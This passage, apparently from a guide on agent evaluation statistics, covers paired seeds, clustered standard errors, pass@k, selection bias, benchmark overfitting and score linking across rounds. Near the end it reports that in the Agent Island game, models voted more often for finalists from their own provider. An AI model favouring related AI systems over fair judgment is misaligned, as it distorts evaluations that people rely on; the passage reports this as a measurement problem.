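With only three runs, the multiple rises to 4.3 and the estimate of the spread is very uncertain. *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning and scheduling problems, therefore reports the standard deviation of its three runs as a description, without computing a confidence interval from it.

### New seeds or more repeats

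Suppose each agent gets *B* = *n* × *r* runs. The paired variance is then 2*d*/*n* + 2*e*/*B*. The second term, run noise, depends only on the total number of runs, while the first shrinks only when new worlds are added. If every run takes the same resources, a new seed reduces the variance more than a repeat does whenever agents respond differently to different worlds. In the example, forty seeds run once give a standard error of 2.5, while ten seeds would still leave 2.2 with unlimited repeats.

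The same argument applies to the tasks in a benchmark. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, consider a budget of 400 runs where the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs of the same task. Running 100 tasks 4 times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

Repeats are still useful when new worlds are scarce or take a lot of resources to prepare. If preparing a world takes *c* times the resources of running both agents in it once, the best number of repeats is about √(*c* × *e*/*d*). With the variances above and *c* = 4, that is four repeats per seed. Generating a world takes almost no resources, so one run per seed is best for generated worlds. Once a benchmark with a fixed list of tasks has used them all, only repeats can reduce the error.

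With only one run per seed, the evaluator sees the combined effect of *D* and *ε* and can't tell an agent that is weak in certain worlds from one that is erratic everywhere. A small pilot with several runs on each of a few seeds can distinguish these problems, which a developer would fix differently.

### Many runs in one world

Suppose agent A scores 5 points higher than agent B on average over all worlds. With the variances above, the gap between their long-run averages in a single world varies around 5 with a standard deviation of √(2 × 25) = 7.1 points, so B is better in about 24% of worlds. An evaluator who happened to choose one of those worlds and ran each agent 100 times would get a standard error of only 1.4 points for the gap, and could confidently conclude that B is better overall.

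That result would be correct for that world. But each agent has only one value of *D* there, which isn't enough to estimate how much *D* varies between worlds. More runs narrow the interval without bringing it closer to the average over worlds, so a ranking from AutoVend's single world may not hold in another.

### Paired seeds in a simulated economy

Pairing reduces variance only if the two agents' scores tend to rise and fall together. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, states this as a theorem that makes no assumption about how a score splits into parts:

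paired variance = independent variance − (2/*n*) × covariance

The covariance measures how strongly the two scores move together from seed to seed. In the worked example it equals the world variance, 400, so the variance of the mean difference is 105 − (2/10) × 400 = 25, as before. If both scores have the same variance and a correlation of *ρ*, a paired run gives as much precision as 1/(1 − *ρ*) independent runs. Here *ρ* is 400/525, or 0.76, so each paired run gives as much precision as 4.2 independent ones.

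Sharma tested the design in TaxAI, a simulated economy with 100 households and a government that learns its tax policy by reinforcement learning. One version of the government could also pay everyone a basic income. Sharma trained both versions on 22 shared seeds under each of three objectives: raising output, reducing inequality, or both. Output per person and wealth inequality were correlated between the two versions, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.99 across the objectives.

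These are the estimated effects of the basic income when the government pursued both goals. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 for perfect equality to 1.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, pairing ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth Gini | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income Gini | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| Taxes as a share of output | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |
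| Output per person (in 100,000s) | −0.94 | −3.14 to 1.26 | −23.05 to 21.17 |

Both columns come from the same 44 runs. Three of the paired intervals exclude zero, though the one for income only barely does, and none of the other intervals do. For output, the paired interval still includes zero, but it is a tenth as wide as the unpaired one.

Correlations will probably be lower for language-model agents. Sharma's agents were policies trained from scratch, and the seed controlled their training as well as the world. Sharma found that the two versions' output differed much less within a seed than between seeds, and suggests that each seed steered both versions toward the same kind of tax system. A language model is already trained, so sharing a world seed only ensures that the agents face the same world. In AutoVend, the rule-based program's result hardly changed between worlds, while most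 of the models' results varied by more than 10% within a single world. If changing the world affects the models about as little as it affects the program, pairing runs by world would cancel very little of the variation there.

Sharing seeds makes the comparison less precise when the two agents' scores are negatively correlated. Suppose one agent stocks umbrellas and the other stocks ice cream, so every rainy seed helps the first and hurts the second. With a correlation of −0.5, the paired difference has 50% more variance than a difference from independent seeds. The paired interval is still valid but wider, and the evaluator can check the correlation in a pilot before choosing a design.

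### Paired seeds with language models

In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) designed a paired test for language-model agents. Their engine computes the probability of each hidden state of the world and shows the model only those probabilities instead of its history. They planned to run every method on the same 300 world seeds with three agent seeds each. They could not afford the approximately 100,000 calls to a paid model that this required, so they ran 40 world seeds with one agent seed.

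One of the two environments is a classic puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors. Listening loses the agent 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. GPT-4o opened the safe door in 38 of 40 episodes with the engine, and in 32 of 40 when it saw only the latest observation.

Judging whether six extra successes could be luck requires the results for each seed as well as these totals. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired successes and failures, counts only the seeds on which the two methods had different results. If the other method also failed on the two seeds where the engine failed, those differing seeds split six to none in the engine's favor, and the exact version of the test gives *p* = 0.03. If the other method succeeded on those two seeds, the split is eight to two and *p* = 0.11.

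In the second environment, a simulated attack on a computer network, the engine averaged −2.8 points (95% interval −16.0 to 10.7), and a version in which the model described its beliefs in its own words averaged 7.9 (−5.2 to 21.1). Chattopadhayay and Halder rightly call such results suggestive. Each interval describes one method alone and includes the variation between worlds, so their overlap doesn't settle which method is better. An interval for the paired difference would be more informative. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting one for every pair of models, along with the correlation between their scores.

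### Sharing a model's random draws

Sharing a world seed does not reduce run noise. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) try to cancel some of that noise in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. The sampler adds a random number to each token's score, as SGLang's deterministic mode does, and coupled generation uses the same random numbers for both models. Two identical models would then write identical answers, so an evaluator would see that neither is better.

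Suppose a question has two possible answers, and model A picks the right one 70% of the time and model B 60% of the time. Under coupling, any draw that is lucky enough for B is also lucky enough for A:

| | Independent draws | Coupled draws |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is right | 28% | 10% |
| Only B is right | 18% | 0% |
| A's average lead | 10 points | 10 points |
| Variance of the difference | 0.45 | 0.09 |

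Coupling the draws doesn't change the average lead, but the evaluator needs only a fifth as many samples to measure it equally well. In experiments on multiple-choice questions about computer science, coupling two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters reduced the number of samples needed by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and disappeared for very different ones.

Coupling can also change a ranking when the evaluation counts wins in head-to-head comparisons. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts, each with one answer that people prefer:

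| Model | Chance of the preferred answer on the two prompts | Win rate, independent draws | Win rate, coupled draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40%, 100% | 15.45% (third) | 5.25% (first) |
| 2 | 48%, 90% | 15.68% (second) | 2.25% (third) |
| 3 | 50%, 89% | 16.23% (first) | 3.00% (second) |

More samples would not remove this disagreement. Corvelo Benz and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent advantage in ordinary rankings may come from the randomness of generation, but in this example it comes from the treatment of ties. Independent draws turn many ties into lucky wins for one model or the other, and the win rate counts wins but ignores losses. If a tie counted as half a win, both methods would rank the models 1, 3, 2, which is also the order of their average chances of giving the preferred answer.

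In their experiment on open-ended questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tied for first with a compressed copy of itself under independent draws, but ranked first alone under coupled draws. GPT-4o was the judge, so the effect of coupling on human rankings remains untested.

The method requires access to the models' token probabilities, and currently the models must also share a vocabulary. It therefore suits a developer comparing two versions of one model. Its benefit in long episodes is doubtful, because once two agents have taken different actions, the same random numbers apply to different texts.

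### How many runs an evaluator needs

Before starting, an evaluator can calculate how many runs it takes to detect a difference that would matter. Bjarnason and colleagues give the usual formula for two agents that each run *n* times through a benchmark:

*n* = 2*σ*²(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²/*δ*²

- *σ* is the standard deviation of an agent's score between complete runs of the benchmark.
- *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting.
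- *z*₁ sets the rate of false alarms, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%.
- *z*₂ sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of size *δ*. It is 0.84 for 80%.

For *σ* = 1.5 points, the median in their software-repair tests, and *δ* = 2 points, the formula gives 2 × 2.25 × 7.85/4 = 8.8, so each agent needs 9 runs. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36 runs per agent, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

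The formula assumes that *σ* is known and that scores follow a normal distribution. Eleven of the twelve configurations passed a normality test, although Bjarnason and colleagues note that the test has little power with ten runs. The formula underestimates the number of runs needed when its result is very small. For a large difference, the result may be one run per agent, but *σ* can't be estimated from one run.

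It also accounts only for noise between runs on a fixed set of tasks. Nine runs can show that one agent beats another on those 500 repairs, but that is weaker evidence about other repairs. Suppose the difference between the agents' chances of success has a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks. The choice of 500 tasks then adds a standard error of 30/√500 ≈ 1.3 points, however many times the agents run, and a 2-point lead would be only 1.5 times that error.

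To plan a test over new worlds, the evaluator replaces 2*σ*² with the variance of the difference on one seed. In the worked example, this variance is 2(25 + 100) = 250 for paired seeds, so detecting a 5-point difference takes 79 seeds. With independent seeds, it takes 330 per agent.

If the number of tasks is fixed, the same calculation gives the smallest difference the test can detect. Jarmak cites an example from Miller in which sampling more answers per question lowered this threshold from 13.2% to 7.5%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for the same purpose, because that changes the behavior being tested.

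### Runs that are not independent

Repeated runs of one task form a cluster because they share that task's difficulty. Twenty runs of one task therefore provide less evidence about the agent's general ability than single runs of twenty tasks, and it is a common mistake to count every run as separate evidence.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show the size of the error with simulated data. They gave each of 20 tasks a random chance of success between 0 and 1 and simulated 20 runs of each. The average success rate was 0.48, but its standard error depends on the question:

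| What the standard error covers | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Performance on these 20 tasks | 0.020 |
| All 400 runs treated as independent | 0.025 |
| Performance on the wider population of tasks | 0.073 |

The middle figure is wrong for both questions. It is too large for the fixed benchmark, since every task gets exactly 20 runs, and only about a third of the right size for the wider population. With more runs it would keep shrinking toward zero, but the evaluator would still have tested only 20 tasks. The calculation can include more levels, since tasks belong to scenarios, such as retail or banking, that may themselves be a sample. It also assumes that the tasks are a random sample, and no formula can correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

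The simplest remedy is to average the runs of each task first and calculate the standard error from those averages. Another is the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the data at random and measures how much the result changes. It has to redraw whole clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests models with several paraphrases of each question, so it redraws each question with all its paraphrases. It cites a 2026 study by Messing in which the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines were 40% to 60% too small. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, Miller's work shows that the correct standard error can be more than three times the naive one.

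The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much the runs of a task resemble one another:

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + run noise)

With *r* runs per task, the naive standard error is too small by a factor of √(1 + (*r* − 1) × ICC). In Milletarì and Kundu's example, the tasks come from a population with an ICC of one third. With 20 runs per task, the factor is 2.7, close to the 2.9 in their data.

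Mustahsan and colleagues measured the intraclass correlation (ICC) by running agents 64 times on every question of GAIA, a test that requires reasoning and tool use. The ICC ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On the 53 easiest questions, GPT-4o scored 22.7%, with a 95% interval from 14.0% to 31.4%. Treating its 3,392 runs as independent would have narrowed the interval to about 1.4 points on either side of the score.

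They also propose the ICC as a measure of reliability, and argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. This is a poor rule, because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task has an ICC of zero (no task is harder for it than another), while one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has an ICC of one. On FRAMES, a set of research questions, GPT-5 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o but had a lower ICC (0.50 against 0.74). The lower ICC is a reason to run GPT-5 more than once, but the standard error of the difference shows whether the 14 points are real.

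### One success or every success

Two agents can have the same average success rate even if one is erratic on every task and the other always solves the same tasks. Two other measures distinguish them: pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works, while pass^k suits a company whose agent must serve every customer correctly.

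If an agent succeeds in *c* of *m* runs of a task, the standard estimates use C(*a*, *k*), the number of ways to choose *k* items from *a*:

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)

They give the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain at least one success, or only successes. Suppose an agent runs three tasks five times each, and *k* is 2. Each task then has ten possible pairs of runs.

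| Task | Successes in 5 runs | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.43 |

Squaring the medium task's success rate gives 0.36 instead of 0.30. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this estimate is too high on average because it can count the same successful run twice. Squaring the overall average also gives 0.36, which is lower than the correct 0.43 because it ignores that the successes are concentrated in the easy task.

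Such concentration can be extreme. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) asked an agent that searches product manuals 739 questions, ten times each. It found the right page in 61.5% of runs. It found the page all ten times for 50.9% of the questions, never for 30.6%, and only some of the time for 18.5%. If every question had had the same 61.5% chance, the agent would have succeeded all ten times on less than 1% of them.

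Whether an agent appears to have improved can depend on the measure used. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks. Training raised the average success rate by 3.9 to 14.5 points in each of the five scenarios. At pass@5, the two versions no longer differed significantly, and at pass@20 they were almost equal. Training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

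An agent that succeeds in 20 of 20 runs gets an estimated pass^k of 1 with an estimated standard error of zero, but its true success rate can be well below 100%. An agent with a true success rate of 86% would also succeed in all 20 runs 5% of the time, and its chance of ten successes in a row (pass^10) is only 22%.

### Skewed scores

Money scores often violate the assumptions behind these intervals. In the earlier example, where four runs end at 500 dollars and a fifth at 9,000, the usual 95% interval for the mean runs from about −2,500 to 6,900 dollars. A shop that can't borrow can't end below zero, so the lower bound is impossible.

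The bootstrap is unreliable with very few runs, because it can only resample the runs that exist. Jarmak reports that in the reinforcement learning study *How Many Random Seeds?*, the bootstrap had a false positive rate of about 10% in comparisons with fewer than ten runs, twice the intended 5%. Welch's *t*-test, which allows the two agents to have different variances, came closer to 5% but still exceeded it in small samples. It was also less reliable when runs split into two groups, such as early failures and complete successes.

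With few runs, listing every result is the most honest way to report them. With more runs, an evaluator can also report the median and the share of runs that lost money, or compare the logarithms of final wealth so that a doubling counts the same at any level of wealth. These measures capture different things from the mean, which is more useful to an investor with a hundred shops than to the owner of one.

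### The bias from choosing the best

These calculations assume that the evaluator reports every run. If run scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. For an agent whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, reporting only the best run would add about 2.3 points on average, as much as the improvement many papers claim for a new method.

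Choosing which seed to report is worse, because scores on a single world vary more than scores on a whole benchmark. If two equally good agents played 20 paired seeds with the variances of the worked example, and someone published only the seed on which their own agent did best, the reported lead would average about 30 points.

A significance test doesn't protect against this bias. Jarmak cites a 2018 study by Reimers and Gurevych that compared single scores from identical systems and found "significant" differences in up to 26% of cases. The tests correctly detected that two particular trained models differed, but this didn't show that one method was better than the other.

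When only significant results get attention, bias can arise even if nobody hides a run. Suppose a new scaffold truly adds 1 point, *σ* is 1.5, and each agent runs three times. The standard error of the difference is 1.2, so only an observed gain above 2.4 points counts as significant. Every significant gain is therefore at least 2.4 times the true gain.

An evaluator can prevent most of this by writing down the seeds, the number of runs and the main measure before the test, and then publishing the result of every run. If the evaluator is picking the best of many agents or prompts, the winner needs a second test on seeds that weren't used to choose it. Its score will usually be lower on the new seeds, because some of the luck that helped it win will not recur.

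## Fixed seeds, fresh seeds and rolling evaluation

If an evaluator publishes a test's seeds, anyone can repeat the test, but developers can also prepare for it. A developer who knows that seed 7 brings the water shop 6, 1 and 8 customers can write an agent that always orders nine bottles on the first morning. That agent ends with 58 coins, the most anyone could earn on that seed. On seed 14, the same order leaves it with 34 coins, 12 fewer than the cautious agent. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, meaning that the agent fits the particular test and not the problem behind it.

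Developers can overfit to fixed seeds without meaning to. A developer who tries fifty prompts on the same ten seeds and keeps the best one has partly selected for luck on those seeds. Published trajectories can also end up in a model's training text.

### Memorised moves in Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games used in reinforcement learning research, is an extreme case. The console has no source of randomness, so in almost every game the same sequence of actions always leads to the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues tested an algorithm called the Brute, which exploits this. It records every sequence of actions it has tried and the screens that followed, repeats the best sequence, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one.

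Their remedy was "sticky actions". At every time step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent that responds to the screen can correct the slip a moment later, but a memorised sequence soon stops matching the state of the game. The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns to choose actions from the screen image:

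| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |

In the deterministic versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN. Sticky actions cut the Brute's score by about 96% in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, but hardly affected DQN's.

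Machado and colleagues also considered varying only the starting state, for example by making the agent wait a random number of steps before it plays. They found this weaker because the game is still deterministic after the start, and methods like the Brute still do well. Many environments for language-model agents have the same weakness, including WebStep, where the seed sets up the website and nothing in the environment is random after that.

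Sticky actions also work only if the agent cannot predict the repeats. If an evaluator generates them from a single published seed, the game is deterministic again, and the Brute could memorise a sequence that works with those repeats. Adding chance events to an episode therefore protects a test against memorisation only if the seed changes too.

### Levels the agent has not seen

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) argued in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that sticky actions are a superficial fix because the agent still passes through nearly identical states in every episode. Their Procgen Benchmark consists of 16 simple video games that use procedural generation, meaning a program builds each level from a seed. The seed determines the layout, the graphics, and where and when objects appear.

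Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels they had not seen. With small training sets, the agents did much better on the training levels in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

In a second experiment, every training episode used the same levels in the same order. The agents learned to complete the first several levels in most games. When Cobbe and colleagues put the levels in random order, performance fell sharply, and they concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

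The figure of 10,000 levels does not apply to language models, because Procgen agents learn from scratch by playing, whereas a language model starts with broad knowledge and may need no practice levels. As in Procgen, though, an evaluator can measure overfitting to seeds only by using some seeds that the developer did not have.

### What fresh seeds leave unchanged

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) describes a generator as a function:

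*world* = *g*(*z*)

Here *z* stands for the sampled details, such as the layout, objects and goal, and *g* is the program that turns them into a working environment. A new seed changes *z* but not *g*. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) expects future benchmarks to generate endless variations of their tasks to prevent overfitting and memorisation. This would stop a model from relying on memorised answers, but the model can still overfit by learning the regularities of *g*.

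Under every AutoVend seed, a product reaches its full attraction once five units are on the shelf, and unexpired stock counts at full cost on the last day. A developer could raise an agent's score on unused seeds by putting both facts into its prompt. An agent's understanding that customers dislike empty shelves is worth measuring, but the exact threshold of five units is useful only in AutoVend.

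The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI. The third version consists of small games without instructions, so the agent must work out the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls the two problems task-specific overfitting, which is preparation for particular games, and domain-specific overfitting, which is preparation for games of this type. To demonstrate the first, the Foundation released a program that replays recorded human moves, much as the Brute would, and scores 100% on every public game.

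For the second, it hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games and then tried those scaffolds on the rest of the public set. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without help and 97.1% with one of the scaffolds. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the scaffold. The scaffold supplied a strategy that happened to suit some of the games.

The earlier, non-interactive versions show signs of the same thing. Their puzzles are grids of coloured squares, which language models receive as grids of numbers. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta" in its reasoning. These are the correct ARC colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colour code. This is strong evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot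 measure how much the training helped.

A generator can also supply training data. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) wrote seeded programs that each build a complete, correct hidden world, such as a retailer's sales records, and then damage the files in known ways for an agent to repair. They made 1,170 environments modelled on the computing and mathematics tasks of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The share of those benchmark tasks that the model solved at least once in five attempts rose by 65%, to 28%, the same share as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

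Its success rate also rose by 150% on a subset of Terminal-Bench 4.0, which the training did not target, so much of the gain was probably general skill. But if a benchmark's generator were public, developers could train on it in the same way. The gain would then appear on both old and new seeds, whether it came from general skill or from knowledge of that generator.

To tell these apart, evaluators have to change the rules themselves. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) does this for a simulated online shop with 51 tools, deriving 200 versions with different tools and data formats. On average, two versions share only about 2% of their combined tools. Changing the environment this much also introduces more faults. Unit tests found bugs in the tool code of 4% of the shop versions and 13.3% of the versions of a similar airline environment, and the developers had to filter these out. Changing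 the seed carries much less of this risk because the code stays the same.

### Testing for a leak

To check whether a model has benefited from published seeds, an evaluator can draw a long list of seeds at random, publish half and keep the other half secret. The two halves are equally hard on average, so if a later model does clearly better on the published half, it has probably trained on those seeds, or its developer has tuned the scaffold to them.

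The two halves contain different worlds, so the evaluator cannot pair them seed by seed. The formula for planning repeated runs still applies if *σ* is the standard deviation of scores from seed to seed. For a pass-or-fail task with a success rate near 50%, *σ* is 50 points. With one run per seed, a 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of detection, the approximate requirements are:

| Advantage on the published seeds | Seeds needed in each half |
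|---|---|
| 20 points | 100 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |

Most agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks than this. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a puzzle-solving system that scored 76.1% on the 120 public tasks used to tune it and 72.9% on 120 held-out tasks, and interprets the small gap as a sign of limited overfitting. With so few tasks, however, the gap has a standard error of about 5.6 points and a 95% interval from about −8 to 14 points, which is consistent with either no overfitting or a substantial amount.

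A model released before the seeds were public can make the test more precise, because it faces the same worlds and cannot have trained on them. The evaluator subtracts the older model's score from the newer model's on each seed, averages these differences within each half, and compares the two averages. With the variances from the earlier worked example, detecting a 5-point leak then takes 157 seeds per half instead of 330. The total number of runs is about the same, since two models play each seed, but the method also corrects for any difference in difficulty between the halves.

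If the gap is close to zero, the evaluator can rule out a large benefit from those particular seeds. The model may still have learned the generator's rules, which would help it equally in both halves.

### Three practices called rolling evaluation

"Rolling" evaluation can mean replacing tasks or seeds on a schedule, testing agents on a moving window of real events, or repeatedly testing an agent that keeps changing, and each of these practices keeps something different fixed.

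Terminal-Bench is a current example of replacing tasks. Version 3.0 introduced a rolling set of 74 tasks in July 2026, and version 4.0 cut it to 66 in August. According to the release announcement, the maintainers removed two tasks because every class of model in the latest generation solved them in all five attempts, two because models refused them, two because solutions had become public, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems. They also revised 20 tasks (19 by the announcement's count) and gave agents eight hours for every task. They added no new tasks, so this round only maintained the existing test.

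Users can now tell from the version number which old results they can keep. If the first digit changes, the tasks or resources have changed and agents have to run again. If the second changes, evaluators can regrade saved outputs with the new tests. If only the third changes, the update affects things like documentation, and old scores remain valid. All tasks are public, and the maintainers mark them with a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that keeps the tasks out of training data only if developers search for it and exclude the text that contains it.

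ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a moving window of real events. Agents estimate the probability of future events, so nobody can train on the answers. New rounds start every two weeks, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. Each round has 500 questions, half from prediction markets and half generated from databases. Answers arrive slowly, and the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) says that a new model has to wait 50 days to join the leaderboard, about the time needed to estimate its accuracy reliably.

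A live test of this kind cannot be repeated, because the web that agents searched on a given day no longer exists. *WorldReasoner* (2026) therefore classes one live benchmark as protected against contamination but not reproducible, and classes a benchmark that replays past dates from stored information as both. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) combines the two approaches by saving search results while events are still unresolved. Its first release covers 150 questions and 614 saved states of the evidence. Switching the search service changed a model's error score by up to 0.043, more than the spread between the models, so two teams using different search tools could easily mistake a difference between the tools for a difference between the models. The saved evidence lets others repeat the test, but a model trained after the events may have their outcomes in its training data.

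The third practice, rolling evaluation, is to repeat the same test as the agent changes. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends repeating an evaluation after a model update, a new prompt template, further training or a shift in the user population. SEAGym does this on a small scale by retesting a self-revising agent after each round.

Fixed seeds work well for testing changes to an agent because they allow a paired comparison of the old and new versions. But a developer who fixes every failure on those seeds will gradually fit the agent to them. A second set of seeds, used rarely and only to confirm an improvement, guards against this.

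### Linking scores from different rounds

When the seeds or tasks change, a raw score mixes the agent's ability with the difficulty of the round. An evaluator can separate them by running the same reference agent in every round:

| | Reference agent | New agent | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 60 | A: 66 | 6 |
| Round 2 | 52 | B: 60 | 8 |

A leads by 6 points on raw score, but B leads by 2 on margin. The reference lost 8 points between the rounds, so A would presumably have lost 8 as well and scored 58 in round 2.

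The comparison depends on the assumption that a change of round moves every agent's score by the same amount. If the second round had more tool failures, which the reference agent handles badly and A handles by retrying, A might have lost only 2 points and scored 64. A would then be the better agent.

Linking also adds noise, because it uses four scores instead of two. If each has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the 2-point lead has a standard error of 3 points and could easily be due to chance. The best solution is to run A again in round 2. If that isn't possible, several reference agents are better than one, because the evaluator can check whether their scores changed by similar amounts.

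On Terminal-Bench they did not. These are the scores of three models on versions 3.0 and 4.0, as listed on Terminal-Bench's page at the data company Snorkel AI:

| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7% | 53.9% | +11.2 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.1% | 44.5% | +10.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.6% | 37.3% | +2.7 points |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 64.8% on version 4.0. That corresponds to 53.6% on version 3.0 if Opus 5 is the reference model, but 62.1% if GPT-5.6 Sol is, so converting the score through only one of them would have given a misleadingly precise answer. The revised task set and time limits may not explain the whole gap, because each version 4.0 score in the table has a margin of 3 to 4 points for variation between runs, and the models' settings may have differed between versions.

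ForecastBench uses the market price as its reference on market questions. It measures errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 or 0. The market's own Brier score serves as the difficulty of a question and is subtracted from the forecaster's. In Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a recalculation of these scores, the "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) have an average of 0.0830 against the market's 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. The published index then converts the difference *d* to a 100-point scale:

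index = 100 × (1 − √(*d* + *C*))

*C* is the average difficulty of all the market questions so far. It rose from about 0.056 in April 2026 to 0.077 in August as harder questions entered the pool. The superforecasters' index therefore fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024 and *d* had not changed. The leading AI system scored 76.6 in August, which put it 1 point ahead of the superforecasters, but comparing its score with their April index would wrongly put it nearly 4 points behind.

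The data cover more than 420,000 forecasts, enough to check the assumption behind the link. Dominus found that when the market's error rises, the average forecaster's error rises only about two thirds as much, so harder questions make forecasters look better relative to the market. Correcting for the superforecasters' particular mix of questions moved *d* only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* still reasonably calls the comparison with AI extrapolated, since the people and the machines answered different questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasting, but the Forecasting Research Institute has itself announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

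A provider can withdraw a hosted model at short notice, whereas no company can withdraw a market price. The evaluator then can't run the model on the next round's seeds, and its saved trajectories cover only the old ones. The evaluator can prepare by running the old reference and its successor together in at least one round, which links the earlier rounds to the later ones. If the provider withdraws the model before then, the evaluator can never make that link. Each handover also adds two more scores and their noise. In the example above, one handover raises the standard error from 3 points to 3.7.

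An open-weight model or a scripted program avoids this risk, since the evaluator can keep a copy. But an old model may eventually fail nearly every task, and its score will then hardly change with the difficulty of the round. A script may react to a harder world quite differently from a language model. Keeping one of each alongside a strong hosted model is a reasonable precaution.

### Agent Island and the renewal of opponents

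A test can also stay fresh because the opponents change. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), language models play a game based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven randomly chosen models talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. There is no answer to memorise, and a new model can always beat the current leader, so the scores have no fixed ceiling.

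Murphy rates the models by giving each a skill *λ* and assuming that it wins a game with this probability:

*P*(*i* wins) = *λ*ᵢ / (sum of *λ* over all seven players)

In 999 games among 49 models, GPT-5.5 had the highest estimated skill, 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 at 3.10. A model rated 5.64 should win 48% of its games against six opponents rated 1, but only 23% against six rated 3.10. A win therefore counts for more against strong opponents, and Murphy can compare two models that never met if they have played some of the same opponents.

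Only the ratios between ratings are meaningful, because doubling every *λ* leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If every model became twice as good at the game, the ratings would not show it. Ratings from separate pools of models cannot be compared unless some models play in both and link them, as a reference agent links two rounds. Murphy dropped some models over time because they were weak, unreliable or expensive, though their old games still count. If no old models were available to play the new ones, the new ratings could not be compared with earlier ones.

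The formula also assumes that a model's skill does not depend on its opponents, but Murphy's own data contradict this. In the final vote, models from a finalist's own provider were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support it than other models were, and the gap was 15.7 points for OpenAI's finalists. The top three models all come from OpenAI, and the ratings do not correct for votes from related models. GPT-5.5's lead is large, but its exact size depends partly on which models were in the pool.

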